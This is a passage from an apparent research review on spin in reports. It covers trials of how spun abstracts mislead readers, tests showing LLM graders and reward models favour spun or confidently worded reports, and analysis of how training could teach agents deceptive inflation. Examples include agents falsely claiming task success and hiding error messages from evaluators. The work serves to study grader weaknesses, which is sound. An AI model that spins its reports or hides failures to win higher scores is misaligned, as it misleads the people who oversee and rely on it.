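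All three models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Newer ones might not improve the method, because it works only if the conclusions mislead the model. A model that is harder to mislead might infer that the trial failed when a conclusion omits the primary outcome, and so give the same verdict in both rounds.

A model might also remember a famous trial and answer correctly regardless of the stated conclusions. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (2026), from the same research group, tested for this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. Given only a paper's identification code, the models were right 63–67% of the time, slightly better than the 58% they would have scored by always answering "success". When the researchers edited the abstracts to reverse the main result, the models followed the edited text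 in 96–99% of cases. Memory seems to have played a small part, and it should matter even less for an agent's report on new work.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to compare how strongly authors claimed their main results in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of 14,149 articles from eight journals. The model identified each article's main result and rated the strength of the claim in each section from 1 to 10. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, claims were weakest in the discussion and strongest in either the abstract or the conclusions. In the other two journals, claims were similarly strong in all three sections.

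This agrees with the hand counts by Boutron and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, who also found less spin in discussions than in main-text conclusions. But authors usually put their caveats in the discussion, so a stronger claim elsewhere may still be justified. Thelwall also gave the model all the sections together, with their headings, and it may have rated abstracts higher because it had learned to associate them with bolder claims. Thelwall did not compare the model's ratings with human ones, because the aim was to find out how a model would rate the claims.

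### Which methods work on reports by models

DeSpin's outcome checks, Ying and colleagues' comparison and Koechli and colleagues' question all require a primary outcome declared in advance. This is part of why Koroleva and colleagues doubt that spin detectors built for trials would work in other fields. Some agent tasks have a target equivalent to a primary outcome, such as the loading time in the web-page example. If DeSpin's prominence rule were adapted to such targets, it would flag the spun report for putting memory and errors first.

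Koechli and colleagues' method would miss the spin in that report if the model read all of it, including the closing note. An evaluator could instead reveal the report one sentence at a time and record when the model first gives the right answer. The model should get there after the first sentence of the plain report, but only after the last sentence of the spun one.

For an open-ended request such as "review these files", an evaluator has to compare the report's claims with its evidence. Thelwall's ratings could be used to compare an agent's closing message with its full report. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system of agents that writes medical reviews, scans its own drafts for 12 warning signs, including superlatives without a citation and words like "clearly" attached to uncertain findings. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored how far 10,641 claims in the abstracts and introductions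 of machine-learning papers went beyond the evidence in the same paper. In one test that changed only the wording and kept the evidence fixed, a version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1 for overstatement, and one beginning "we formally prove" scored 0.85. Agreement with two human experts was fair (0.62, where 1 is perfect), but each expert rated only 30 claims.

Methods of this kind catch exaggeration, but they would not flag the spun web-page report. They may also differ in which texts they rate as bad. In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) used four automatic measures to check whether the abstracts of 10,000 papers were faithful to their articles. The highest correlation between any two measures was 0.52, and one measure was almost unrelated to the other three.

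Language models can also make the opposite mistake of adding unsupported caveats, and a poorly designed detector would reward it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would survive peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra produced 1.30 caveats per 100 words that the source text did not support, compared with 0.04 in the authors' originals. Scales for rating spin treat it as less severe when a conclusion expresses uncertainty, so a detector built on them could give a good score to text that includes vague caveats but omits the real weakness. Liao and colleagues avoid this by checking each sentence against the evidence the writer had, and by counting limitations found there separately from doubts the writer invented.

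## What spin does to human readers

The last step in the hypothesis is that readers of a spun report understand the results less accurately. Medical researchers have tested this on people. They take a text that contains spin, rewrite it without the spin, give each reader one version at random, and ask how well the reader thinks the treatment works. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the two groups' answers must come from the text.

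### Clinicians reading abstracts

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) reports the first experiment of this kind, SPIIN, which recruited 300 clinicians who had run trials, published them or reviewed grant applications. Each read one abstract of a cancer trial with a nonsignificant primary outcome, either as published, with spin in its conclusions, or rewritten without it. They then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference was 0.71 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.07 to 1.35.

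The effect of spin was small compared with how much the clinicians' scores varied, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen reader of the spun abstract would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of the unspun one about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. On average, readers of the spun abstract still thought a benefit unlikely.

The clinicians also rated the trials as less rigorous when the abstract had spin (4.5 against 5.1), so they seem to have noticed a problem. Some of the spun abstracts did not identify the primary outcome or reported its results incompletely, which would make a careful reader suspicious. But spin still gave the clinicians a more favourable impression of the treatment. It also made them more interested in reading the full paper (5.1 against 4.3), where they might have found the missing results.

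SPIIN measured the combined effect of several kinds of spin. The researchers changed every section of the abstracts, including which secondary results appeared, so the 0.71-point effect reflects omissions as well as wording and emphasis.

Two later experiments are less informative. *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts of randomized controlled trials* (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2026) describes a similar test with 190 clinicians and researchers and ten abstracts about treatments for depression. Spin raised the perceived effectiveness of the treatment by an estimated 0.53 points, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.07, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as SPIIN's. In *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, Khanpara and Prakash (2021) describe a trial in which physiotherapists read one abstract with or without spin. Most of those who read the spun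 version did not spot the spin, and they were moderately more confident in the treatment.

### Patients reading news stories

The largest effects are in readers without research training. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) used 30 widely shared news stories about drug studies, all with spin in both the headline and the text. Each of the three experiments covered a different type of study and had 300 participants from an American online community for patients and caregivers. Participants rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10.

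| Study in the news story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

In the last row, a random reader of the spun story would give a higher score than a random reader of the plain one about 74% of the time. Boutron and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger than in SPIIN because the clinicians in SPIIN had more research experience, and because abstracts contain less spin and more checkable data than news stories.

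The way the researchers rewrote the stories may also explain part of the gap. They removed the spin, but they also added cautions to every story. Their standard caution for animal and laboratory studies was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested this way are ever approved for patients. The plain versions therefore included new reasons for doubt, and nobody can tell how much of the gap came from these and how much from removing the spin.

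Despite the cautions, readers of the plain stories about animal and laboratory studies were still fairly optimistic, rating the treatment's chances at 5.8 out of 10. The sample may be unusual, because the researchers invited more than 80,000 people to find 900, but over half of the participants said they relied on news stories when making health decisions.

### When the abstract states the main result

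Spin had no detectable effect on perceived benefit in the DOCTOR trial, reported in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues, 2017). The trial randomised 622 Japanese primary care physicians and analysed answers from 567. Each physician read one of five abstracts about psychiatric or menopausal symptoms, with either the original overstated conclusion or a rewritten one.

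Unlike the SPIIN team, they changed only the conclusion. They made sure both versions gave the primary outcome and its result, adding them from the full paper if the original abstract had left them out. A physician who read the whole abstract could therefore see that the conclusion didn't match the results.

Physicians rated the treatment's benefit at 4.10 out of 10 with the overstated conclusion and 4.18 without it. The interval for the effect of overstatement runs from −0.42 to 0.28, so an effect as large as SPIIN's average is unlikely. Physicians rated the overstated conclusions almost a full point less valid (3.88 against 4.84). In the abstract, 63% said they had relied most on the results and 16% on the conclusion, although 42% said they usually read the conclusion first.

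The physicians who answered were probably better readers than most. Only 11% of those invited visited the website, most participants had attended a workshop on evidence-based medicine, and more than 90% had read an abstract in the past month. The researchers had also told them they would be scoring an abstract, which may have made them read more carefully than they would at work.

Physicians varied a good deal in how well they judged the conclusions, which the average doesn't show. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) counted physicians as correct if they scored the validity of an overstated conclusion below 5, or that of a rewritten one at 5 or above. By this standard, 127 of the 286 physicians (44%) who read an overstated conclusion judged it wrongly.

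Physicians who had led a research project did better on the overstated conclusions, but partly because they marked everything down:

| | Gave a low mark to an overstated conclusion | Gave a low mark to a rewritten conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Had led research | 71 of 106 (67%) | 47 of 94 (50%) |
| Had not led research | 88 of 180 (49%) | 75 of 187 (40%) |

For each additional ten years since graduation, physicians' odds of correctly judging an overstated conclusion fell by about a third. There was no such decline for the rewritten conclusions, so older physicians were not just more generous in their ratings. Tsujimoto and colleagues suggest that younger physicians benefited from the introduction of evidence-based medicine into Japanese medical schools after 2001. Yet attending a workshop on evidence-based medicine made no measurable difference, and neither did reading more abstracts.

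These figures measure whether physicians accepted the conclusion as valid. They don't show that the 127 also overrated the treatment, and the main trial found no such effect on average.

### Adding a general caveat

If a plain statement of the results protects readers, a statement of the study's limitations might too. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues tested this in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews on readers' interpretation* (2014). They used 30 abstracts of systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. All 30 abstracts concluded in favour of the treatment. The researchers wrote a limitations section of one or two sentences for each and placed it just before the conclusion. In one, they wrote that the review's trials were small and had poor methods, that none was blinded or used a placebo, and that two had closed early.

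The 300 readers were clinicians who had published trials. On a scale from 0 to 10, their confidence in the results averaged 4.4 with the limitations section and 4.6 without it, a difference of 0.19 (−0.37 to 0.74). The section also made no clear difference to their confidence in the conclusion or to how much they thought the treatment would help patients.

Yavchitz and colleagues point out that these readers were experts, about half of whom had written a systematic review. The readers may have assumed the usual weaknesses without being told, which would explain why their confidence was low in both groups. The conclusions also stayed the same, so readers saw a favourable verdict right after the caveat. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the interval includes a drop in confidence as large as the effect of spin in SPIIN.

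### Does admitting the failure protect readers?

These results would be consistent if a plain statement that the main result had failed protected readers from spin but a general caveat did not. Every abstract in DOCTOR reported the primary result clearly, whereas some of the spun abstracts in SPIIN reported it incompletely. The limitations sections gave reasons to doubt the evidence in general but did not contradict the conclusion.

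An experiment with an invented trial suggests that the wording of the statement also matters. *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation* (Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke, 2022) analysed answers from 297 people in France and the UK, four-fifths of them students in health subjects. Each read one of four abstracts comparing two drugs for back pain, Naranex and Bulofil. In all four, patients on Naranex improved by 1.31 points more on a 24-point disability scale. The researchers varied whether this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) or not (p = 0.06), and whether the abstract contained spin.

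Both versions with the nonsignificant result included the p-value and the confidence interval. The plain version added that there was "no statistically significant difference". The spun version instead stated that Naranex had improved patients' scores compared with Bulofil, repeated the claim in its title, and described favourable results in women and in patients who took their medication as directed.

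Participants then rated their agreement that Naranex was better, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The median was 1 for the plain version and 6 for the spun one, even though the spun version gave p = 0.06 and most participants had said they could define statistical significance. When the result was significant, the median was 7 with or without spin, so spin could not have raised it.

However, readers of the spun version were not clearly wrong, because the best estimate did favour Naranex and a p-value of 0.06 does not show that two drugs are equally good. Readers of the plain versions went from firmly disagreeing to firmly agreeing when the p-value moved from 0.06 to 0.04, although the average benefit was the same. They may have relied more on the abstract's stated conclusion than on its numbers, and a plainly worded conclusion can also be too strong.

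In the web-page example from the start, the closing note, "loading time is 3.8 seconds; the target was 2.0", gives the figures but leaves readers to work out that the job failed. The plain report tells them that "the work has missed its main goal". If people read agents' reports as these participants read abstracts, the note would protect them from spin less than the plain statement would, even if each opened its report.

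The evidence for this explanation is still weak because it comes from comparing trials that differed in many other ways. DOCTOR gave both groups the primary result, so it could not show what would have happened if that result had been left out. Its readers were primary care physicians, while SPIIN's were clinicians with research experience, and the abstracts covered different diseases. The two estimates of spin's effect, 0.71 and −0.07, are also only just far enough apart to make chance an unlikely explanation.

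DOCTOR's overstatements were milder as well. One of the five "overstated" conclusions opened with strong evidence that the treatment did not relieve hot flushes and similar symptoms, before mentioning possible small improvements in sleep and mood. Another opened with praise for the treatment's effect on patients' work, but then reported that it had not improved symptoms. Conclusions like these might have misled few readers even if the results section had been less clear.

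The evidence on caveats has a similar problem. The systematic reviews had favourable results, so a limitations section had no failed main result to disclose. Yavchitz and colleagues also mainly measured readers' confidence in the results, while SPIIN and DOCTOR mainly measured how beneficial readers thought the treatment was. General cautions may have contributed to the large differences in the news trials, where the readers were patients and the cautions included striking figures.

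A direct test would compare four versions of the same abstract, with a spun or plain conclusion and with or without a clear statement that the main result had failed. If the explanation is right, spin should raise readers' ratings much more when that statement is missing.

### When early or late information weighs more

None of these experiments changed only the order of the information. In the limitations trial, for example, the caveat always came just before the conclusion. People may not even read in the printed order, since 42% of the physicians in DOCTOR start with the conclusion.

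Solomon Asch tested the effect of order in *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). He read people a list of words describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another group heard the same words in reverse. Those who heard the good qualities first tended to describe an able person with some faults, while those who heard the bad ones first more often described someone whose faults got in the way of their abilities. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early information counts for more than late information, and the opposite is called a recency effect.

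Asch thought that the first words changed how people understood the later ones. Stubbornness might seem principled in someone first described as "intelligent" but merely difficult in someone first described as "envious". Another possibility is that people pay less attention as a list goes on. When Norman Anderson and Stephen Hubert asked some participants in a 1963 study to recall the words as well as give their impression, the primacy effect largely disappeared. If attention is the problem, a reader who has to account for every line of a report should weigh a buried weakness properly, but if the opening changes the meaning of what follows, even a careful reader may take a missed target for a minor detail.

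Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, tried to explain why some experiments find primacy and others recency. In their belief-adjustment model, people start from their current belief and adjust it as evidence arrives. The size of each adjustment depends on where the belief already stands. Bad news lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and good news raises a low opinion more than a high one. If belief S runs from 0 to 1, a simple version is:

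after good news: new S = S + a(1 − S)

after bad news: new S = S − bS

Suppose a reader is undecided about whether an agent has done its job, with a belief of 0.5, and the two pieces of news have strengths a = b = 0.5. Good news raises the belief to 0.75, and bad news then cuts it to 0.375. In the opposite order, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The reader ends up more favourable when the good news comes last, which is the reverse of what front-loading is supposed to achieve.

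The model predicts this recency effect when people revise their opinion after each item. When they give a single judgement at the end, it predicts primacy if the items are few and simple, because the first item sets the starting point and people adjust too little for the rest. If the items are complex, people tend to revise as they go even when not asked to, so recency returns. In a long series, people respond less to later items as they tire or settle on a view, which favours primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn found broad support for this pattern in earlier studies and in their own experiments.

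The effect of order in a spun report should therefore depend on how people read it. Someone who skims a short closing message and forms one overall impression is likely to give the opening too much weight. Someone who weighs each claim in turn may end up thinking most about the missed target, and the late disclosure could count against the agent. Anyone who stops early will not see the disclosure, and many readers at least start with the summary. *A Brief Overview of Spin*, from metaresearch.nl, cites a 2024 study in which 98.6% of health academics and researchers read the abstract first.

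Asch's experiment is only loosely comparable to agents' reports. Asch described each quality in one word, whereas a buried weakness usually gets less space than the good news and also comes later. A note at the end of a report may carry little weight because it is late, because it is short, or because the word "Notes" makes it look unimportant.

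## Whether automated graders favour spin

Models can learn to spin from their grading only if the grader, often another language model, scores a spun report above a plain one. In the closest thing to a direct test, Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models the cancer abstracts that clinicians had read in SPIIN.

### Models reading spun abstracts

The spun and rewritten versions of each abstract differed by at most 25 words, so length is unlikely to explain a difference in ratings. Generic labels such as "treatment A" replaced the drug names. Each model answered SPIIN's five questions about every abstract with only a number from 0 to 10.

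On average, the models rated the treatment's likely benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract was spun. The difference for clinicians was 0.71 points, and all 22 models exceeded it. The models' average difference was also larger than the 2.3-point difference among patients who read news stories about randomised trials, although the patients and models read different texts.

Some of this gap may be a reasonable response to different information. In one trial, researchers added a new technique to the usual examination for precancerous changes of the cervix. The spun abstract reported a favourable result for women with mildly abnormal tests and concluded that the addition was clinically meaningful. The rewritten abstract reported the result for all the women and concluded that the addition was no more effective. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the spun version and 3 for the rewritten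 one. A reader who believed each conclusion would also rate the spun version higher, as the health students in Jankowski's back-pain experiment did. SPIIN's clinicians seem to have doubted both versions. But both abstracts describe the same trial, so a grader that behaved like GPT-4o Mini would reward an agent for how it wrote up its work.

Yun and colleagues repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. The gap in perceived benefit fell to 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o removed spin less thoroughly than the human editors had. The models generally rated the spun versions higher on all five questions, including rigour, on which SPIIN's clinicians had rated them lower.

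Spin also remained when the models summarised the cancer abstracts in language suitable for a ten-year-old. Three of the models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. The gap was 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, and it depended much more on which model did the rating than on which wrote the summary. No people rated the summaries, and the experiment could not show whether summarising made the spin stronger or weaker. But if one model condenses an agent's report before another grades it, the summary will probably still contain the spin.

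All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current graders may be harder to sway. The benefit question is also only roughly equivalent to grading. It is like asking how well a job went, but many graders also score how clear or helpful an answer is.

### Recognising spin without allowing for it

Six of the models correctly identified spin in more than 80% of the abstracts, yet they were generally more influenced by it than the clinicians were.

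The researchers' prompts may explain this. The detection prompt defined spin, gave examples and required a yes or no answer. The rating prompt did not mention spin and required a number straight away, so the model could not first compare the conclusion with the results in writing. The two prompts were also separate, so even if a model had just identified spin, that answer was not in its context when it rated the treatment.

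Yun and colleagues tried three ways of bringing the two tasks together:

| Added to the rating prompt | Average gap, 22 models | GPT-4o Mini on the cervical trial (spun, rewritten) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.38 | 7, 3 |
| The model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 7, 2 |
| The correct verdict | 1.94 | 6, 2 |
| An instruction to look for spin, then rate | 1.14 | 4, 2 |

When the models looked for spin first, the gap shrank by about two-thirds but was still larger than the clinicians'. On the 150 other abstracts, however, the models detected spin only 60% of the time. Their own verdicts barely changed the gap there (2.00 points against 1.99), while the correct verdicts cut it to 1.05.

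These prompts also included an instruction to treat spun text with more scepticism. A model could narrow the gap by taking off a few points whenever the word "contains" appeared, without understanding the trial any better. This might be good enough for a grader, but it would also penalise honest reports that the model wrongly labelled as spun.

Automated peer reviewers show a similar split between what they notice and how they score. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had a model write papers about experiments that never took place, and three OpenAI models reviewed them. Between 32% and 82% of the papers scored high enough to be accepted, depending on the type of fabrication and the acceptance threshold. Reviewers often raised a concern about a paper's integrity and still gave it an accepting score.

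Jiang and colleagues then added an integrity check to the review. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. Half the papers in this test were genuine conference submissions, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. The writing model was following instructions to fabricate, so the experiment is evidence that the graders are weak, not that models learn to fabricate in training.

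### Whether favourable words score higher

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested how ten open reward models score individual words. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every item in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies range from roughly 128,000 to 256,000 words and word fragments.

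Words with positive associations scored higher, as they should for that question. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and on average the models were more sensitive to differences among negative words, though only five of the ten followed this pattern individually.

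The reward models' preference therefore depended on the question, so they were not simply rewarding cheerfulness. A request for a progress report calls for neither something good nor something bad, so the experiment doesn't show which way a reward model would lean. If it treated the request like the "greatest thing" question, changing "faster" to "dramatically faster" might raise the score more than softening "failed" to "fell short". Christian and colleagues also point out that developers ask people which answer is better, never which is worse, and that this may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. This evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, which are too short to contain a buried weakness.

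Praise from others has a more consistent effect. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that when models were told that readers had endorsed one of two texts, every model tested shifted towards that text on every task. An agent that wrote "users were delighted with the new page" might benefit from the same effect.

### Confident closing messages

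Unlike abstracts, agents' reports often come with a log that the grader can see. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether seeing the log helps, using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents changed flights, processed refunds and fixed phones. A database recorded whether each task had succeeded. The agent claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 failures. These false successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

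Five language models graded a sample of 295 conversations under several prompts. Advani measured how often a grader was more suspicious of a randomly chosen false success than of a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.64. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did no better than the other three. Giving graders the full task specification barely helped. A simple program trained on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the transcripts contained usable clues.

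Advani attributes the failure to confident closing language. Three of the graders scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a conversation ended with a claim of success than when it ended with an admission of failure. In 70% to 82% of comparisons between failed conversations, graders were more suspicious of the agent that had admitted the failure. If developers used such a grader in training, an agent that had failed would score better by hiding the failure.

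But the wording can't be the whole cause, because that preference appeared under all five prompts, including one that removed the closing message and one that removed everything the agent had written. Agents that admit failure may also leave more visible signs of trouble, such as error messages, earlier in the conversation. Removing the closing message improved four of the five graders, but never by more than 0.08. A more direct test rewrote honest admissions as confident claims and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. This changed the grader's verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

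These findings count against the idea that graders favour a passage simply because it comes first, since the closing message is the last thing in the transcript. A user who skips the log, though, reads that message first and often reads nothing else. Graders may rely on whichever passage announces the outcome, wherever it appears. Advani did not test whether a claim carries more weight at the start of the closing message than at its end. The claims in that study were also false, whereas the spun web-page report contains only true statements.

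Presentation seems to affect graders less when they can check the answer directly. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested Kev-4B, a small model built to give quick verdicts, on pairs of answers where the worse one was sometimes more elaborate. Kev-4B's accuracy was 26 points lower in those cases, but the loss disappeared when it had a correct reference answer. Advani's task specifications did not have this effect, probably because they described what the database should contain, but the grader still had to work out from the transcript whether it did.

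### Two different position effects

Researchers use "position bias" for two tendencies in graders. A grader comparing two answers may prefer the one it sees first, and a grader may also give more weight to the opening of a single answer than to the rest of it. *BiasScope* (2026) defines the term to cover both, as a preference for information in particular positions "in the input or output". Only extra weight on an answer's opening could reward front-loading, because a model controls the order of its own sentences but not whether the grader sees its answer first.

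Most published evidence is about the order in which a grader sees two answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 graders on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and found that they favoured the answer shown first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a smaller study of 29 questions, the first answer won on 21 questions when GPT-4o Mini was the grader and on 17 when GPT-4.1 Mini was, a result that could be due to chance.

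The preference varies by model and task. In *Presentation Sensitivity*, one model favoured the second text on all three tasks, another showed almost no preference, and a third changed direction from task to task. The preference can also be very small. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that, on one set of difficult pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed only 1.4% to 2.6% of verdicts from graders that reasoned before deciding, compared with 38.6% of Kev-4B's.

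An evaluator can correct for bias from answer order by showing each pair in both orders, or avoid it by scoring each answer alone. Reward models score answers alone, so answer order can affect them only through the human or model comparisons they were trained on. Neither swapping the order nor scoring answers alone would correct a grader that gave too much weight to the first paragraph of every answer.

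### The weight of an answer's opening

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested how much of an answer a reward model needs. They trained small reward models on pairs of answers cut off partway through, then measured how often the models preferred the better answer in a standard benchmark. With one training set, a model trained on complete answers was right 75.9% of the time. Training on only the first 40% of each answer gave 76.4%, and training on the first quarter gave 69.9%. With another set, keeping only the first half of each answer raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%.

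This could mean that the people or models who chose between the answers were mostly influenced by the openings, or that good answers tend to be good throughout, so the first half is a fair sample of the whole. The difference matters for spin, where the opening is deliberately unrepresentative, but Qi and colleagues did not test answers of that kind. Still, if the later parts of answers add so little during training, a reward model may get few chances to learn that a weakness near the end matters.

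Reward models can sometimes lower their scores when an answer ends badly. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks one model's score over the course of answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" The score for "Rome" fell when the answer continued "Rome, GA", a city in the American state of Georgia. But an error that makes a short answer wrong is much harder to overlook than a true note about loading time at the end of a long report. The researchers had also trained this reward model to give consistent scores partway through an answer, so others may behave differently.

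Summaries offer another way to see which parts of a text a model gives weight to. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. They divided each source into three equal parts and measured how similar the summary was in meaning to each part, using numerical representations of the texts. Their primacy score is the share of summaries that are clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle:

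primacy score = (number of texts where s(beginning) > s(middle) + 0.05) / (number of texts)

The similarity between the summary and a given part of the source is s, with 1 being the closest possible match. The scores ranged from 5.4% to 7.6% for reviews and from 4.0% to 6.1% for interviews. Average similarities differed little, at 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle and end.

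These figures are hard to interpret because the score does not count summaries that lean towards the middle instead. Writers also tend to introduce their subject at the start, so a good summary may legitimately resemble the beginning. Alessa and colleagues would have had to reorder the sources to distinguish this from a bias towards the beginning. They found that 14.5% to 34.5% of review summaries changed the tone of the original, but the most common change was from positive to neutral, which is the opposite of spin.

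Studies that change the order of what a model reads find mixed effects. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that summaries of several news articles follow the first article most closely. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 read two documents that disagreed, and the way the prompt described the sources shifted its answer about four times as much as their order did. The effect of order varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headings. *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) reordered the sentences within a passage and found that models answered slightly better when the most useful hints came first. None of these studies tested models as graders.

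The closest test of putting good news first is a version of Solomon Asch's word-list experiment. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, made 200 pairs of fictional job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three favourable and three unfavourable adjectives, but one list began with the favourable ones and the other with the unfavourable ones. Shown both candidates together, GPT-4o chose the one with the favourable adjectives first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash split evenly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose because the candidates were identical.

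When the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, the pattern reversed:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating with good qualities first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Higher rating with bad qualities first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Same rating | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

All three models tended to favour candidates whose good qualities came last. Hämäläinen suggests that models may give more weight to nearby words because they learn by predicting the next one. Reward models also score answers separately, and front-loading would lower an agent's score if they behaved the same way. But lists of six adjectives are very different from reports, and the models had to reply immediately with a single number. The lists also gave every quality equal weight, whereas a report indicates which results matter most.

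No published experiment seems to have moved the bad news within a single answer without changing any sentence, then had a grader score each version. Yun and colleagues' abstracts differed in wording and content as well as emphasis, so their gap of 3.38 points can't be attributed to placement. An evaluator could test placement with the web-page report by moving the note about loading time from the end to the beginning and having several graders score the two versions separately, with and without the agent's log. If the scores stayed the same, any reward for spin in that report would have to come from its wording or what it leaves out.

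## Whether training teaches models to spin

Even if graders sometimes prefer spun reports, training will teach spin only if spin raises scores on average. Whether it does depends partly on how often graders read far enough to find what the opening left out.

### When spin pays

Suppose a job has gone badly, and a plain report of it always scores 5 out of 10. A spun report of the same job scores 8 if the grader reads only the opening, and 4 if the grader reads everything. If graders read everything in a proportion p of cases, the spun report's average score is

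8(1 − p) + 4p = 8 − 4p

This is more than 5 whenever p is below 0.75, so spin is the better strategy unless graders read to the end at least three-quarters of the time.

Tougher grading has limited effect when few graders read the whole report. If graders who read everything gave the spun report 0 instead of 4, it would still have the higher average score whenever p was below 0.375. If only one grader in ten finished the report, that grader would have to give the spun version −22 to make the two versions' average scores equal, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 10.

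The threshold also changes if people compare the two reports instead of scoring them. Under the formula for reward models, a three-point lead means 95% of skimmers prefer the spun report, and a one-point deficit means 27% of thorough readers do. The spun report then wins most comparisons if p is below about 0.66. The threshold is lower because a comparison records only which report won, so the skimmers' strong preference counts for less than in an average of scores.

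These scores are invented, and real ones would vary with the grader and the task. The calculation also leaves out two obstacles to learning spin. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces sometimes, and the gain in score has to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But a model can learn to spin without learning how graders read.

### Graders who see only part of the work

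Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what a model learns from people who see only part of what it did. In their analysis, an evaluator sees a log, forms a belief about what really happened, and tends to prefer whichever run seems better under that belief. Training on those choices makes the agent's work appear as good as possible to the evaluator. The evaluator can make two kinds of error:

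overestimate = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimate = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Lang and colleagues compare the trained agent with the agent that would perform best in reality. The trained agent shows "deceptive inflation" if evaluators overestimate it more than they would the best agent and its work also looks better to them. It shows "overjustification" if evaluators underestimate it less but its work is actually worse, because it sacrificed too much quality to make a good impression. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

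In the scoring example, both reports describe the same job, worth 5. A grader who skims the spun report rates the job an 8, overestimating it by 3 points. An agent that learned to write such reports would show deceptive inflation, even if its work was no worse than before.

According to the main theorem, if the agent that scores highest in training is not actually the best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, so it could cover a grader who always stops after the opening, but not one who sometimes reads on. Spin reaches a grader through the agent's report on its work. Lang and colleagues leave out such reports, and their evaluators read the output of commands instead. Applying the theorem to spin would require treating the agent's report as part of what happened.

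One example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. When the log shows nothing about a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors. If the evaluator thinks hidden errors are unlikely enough, the agent learns to hide them.

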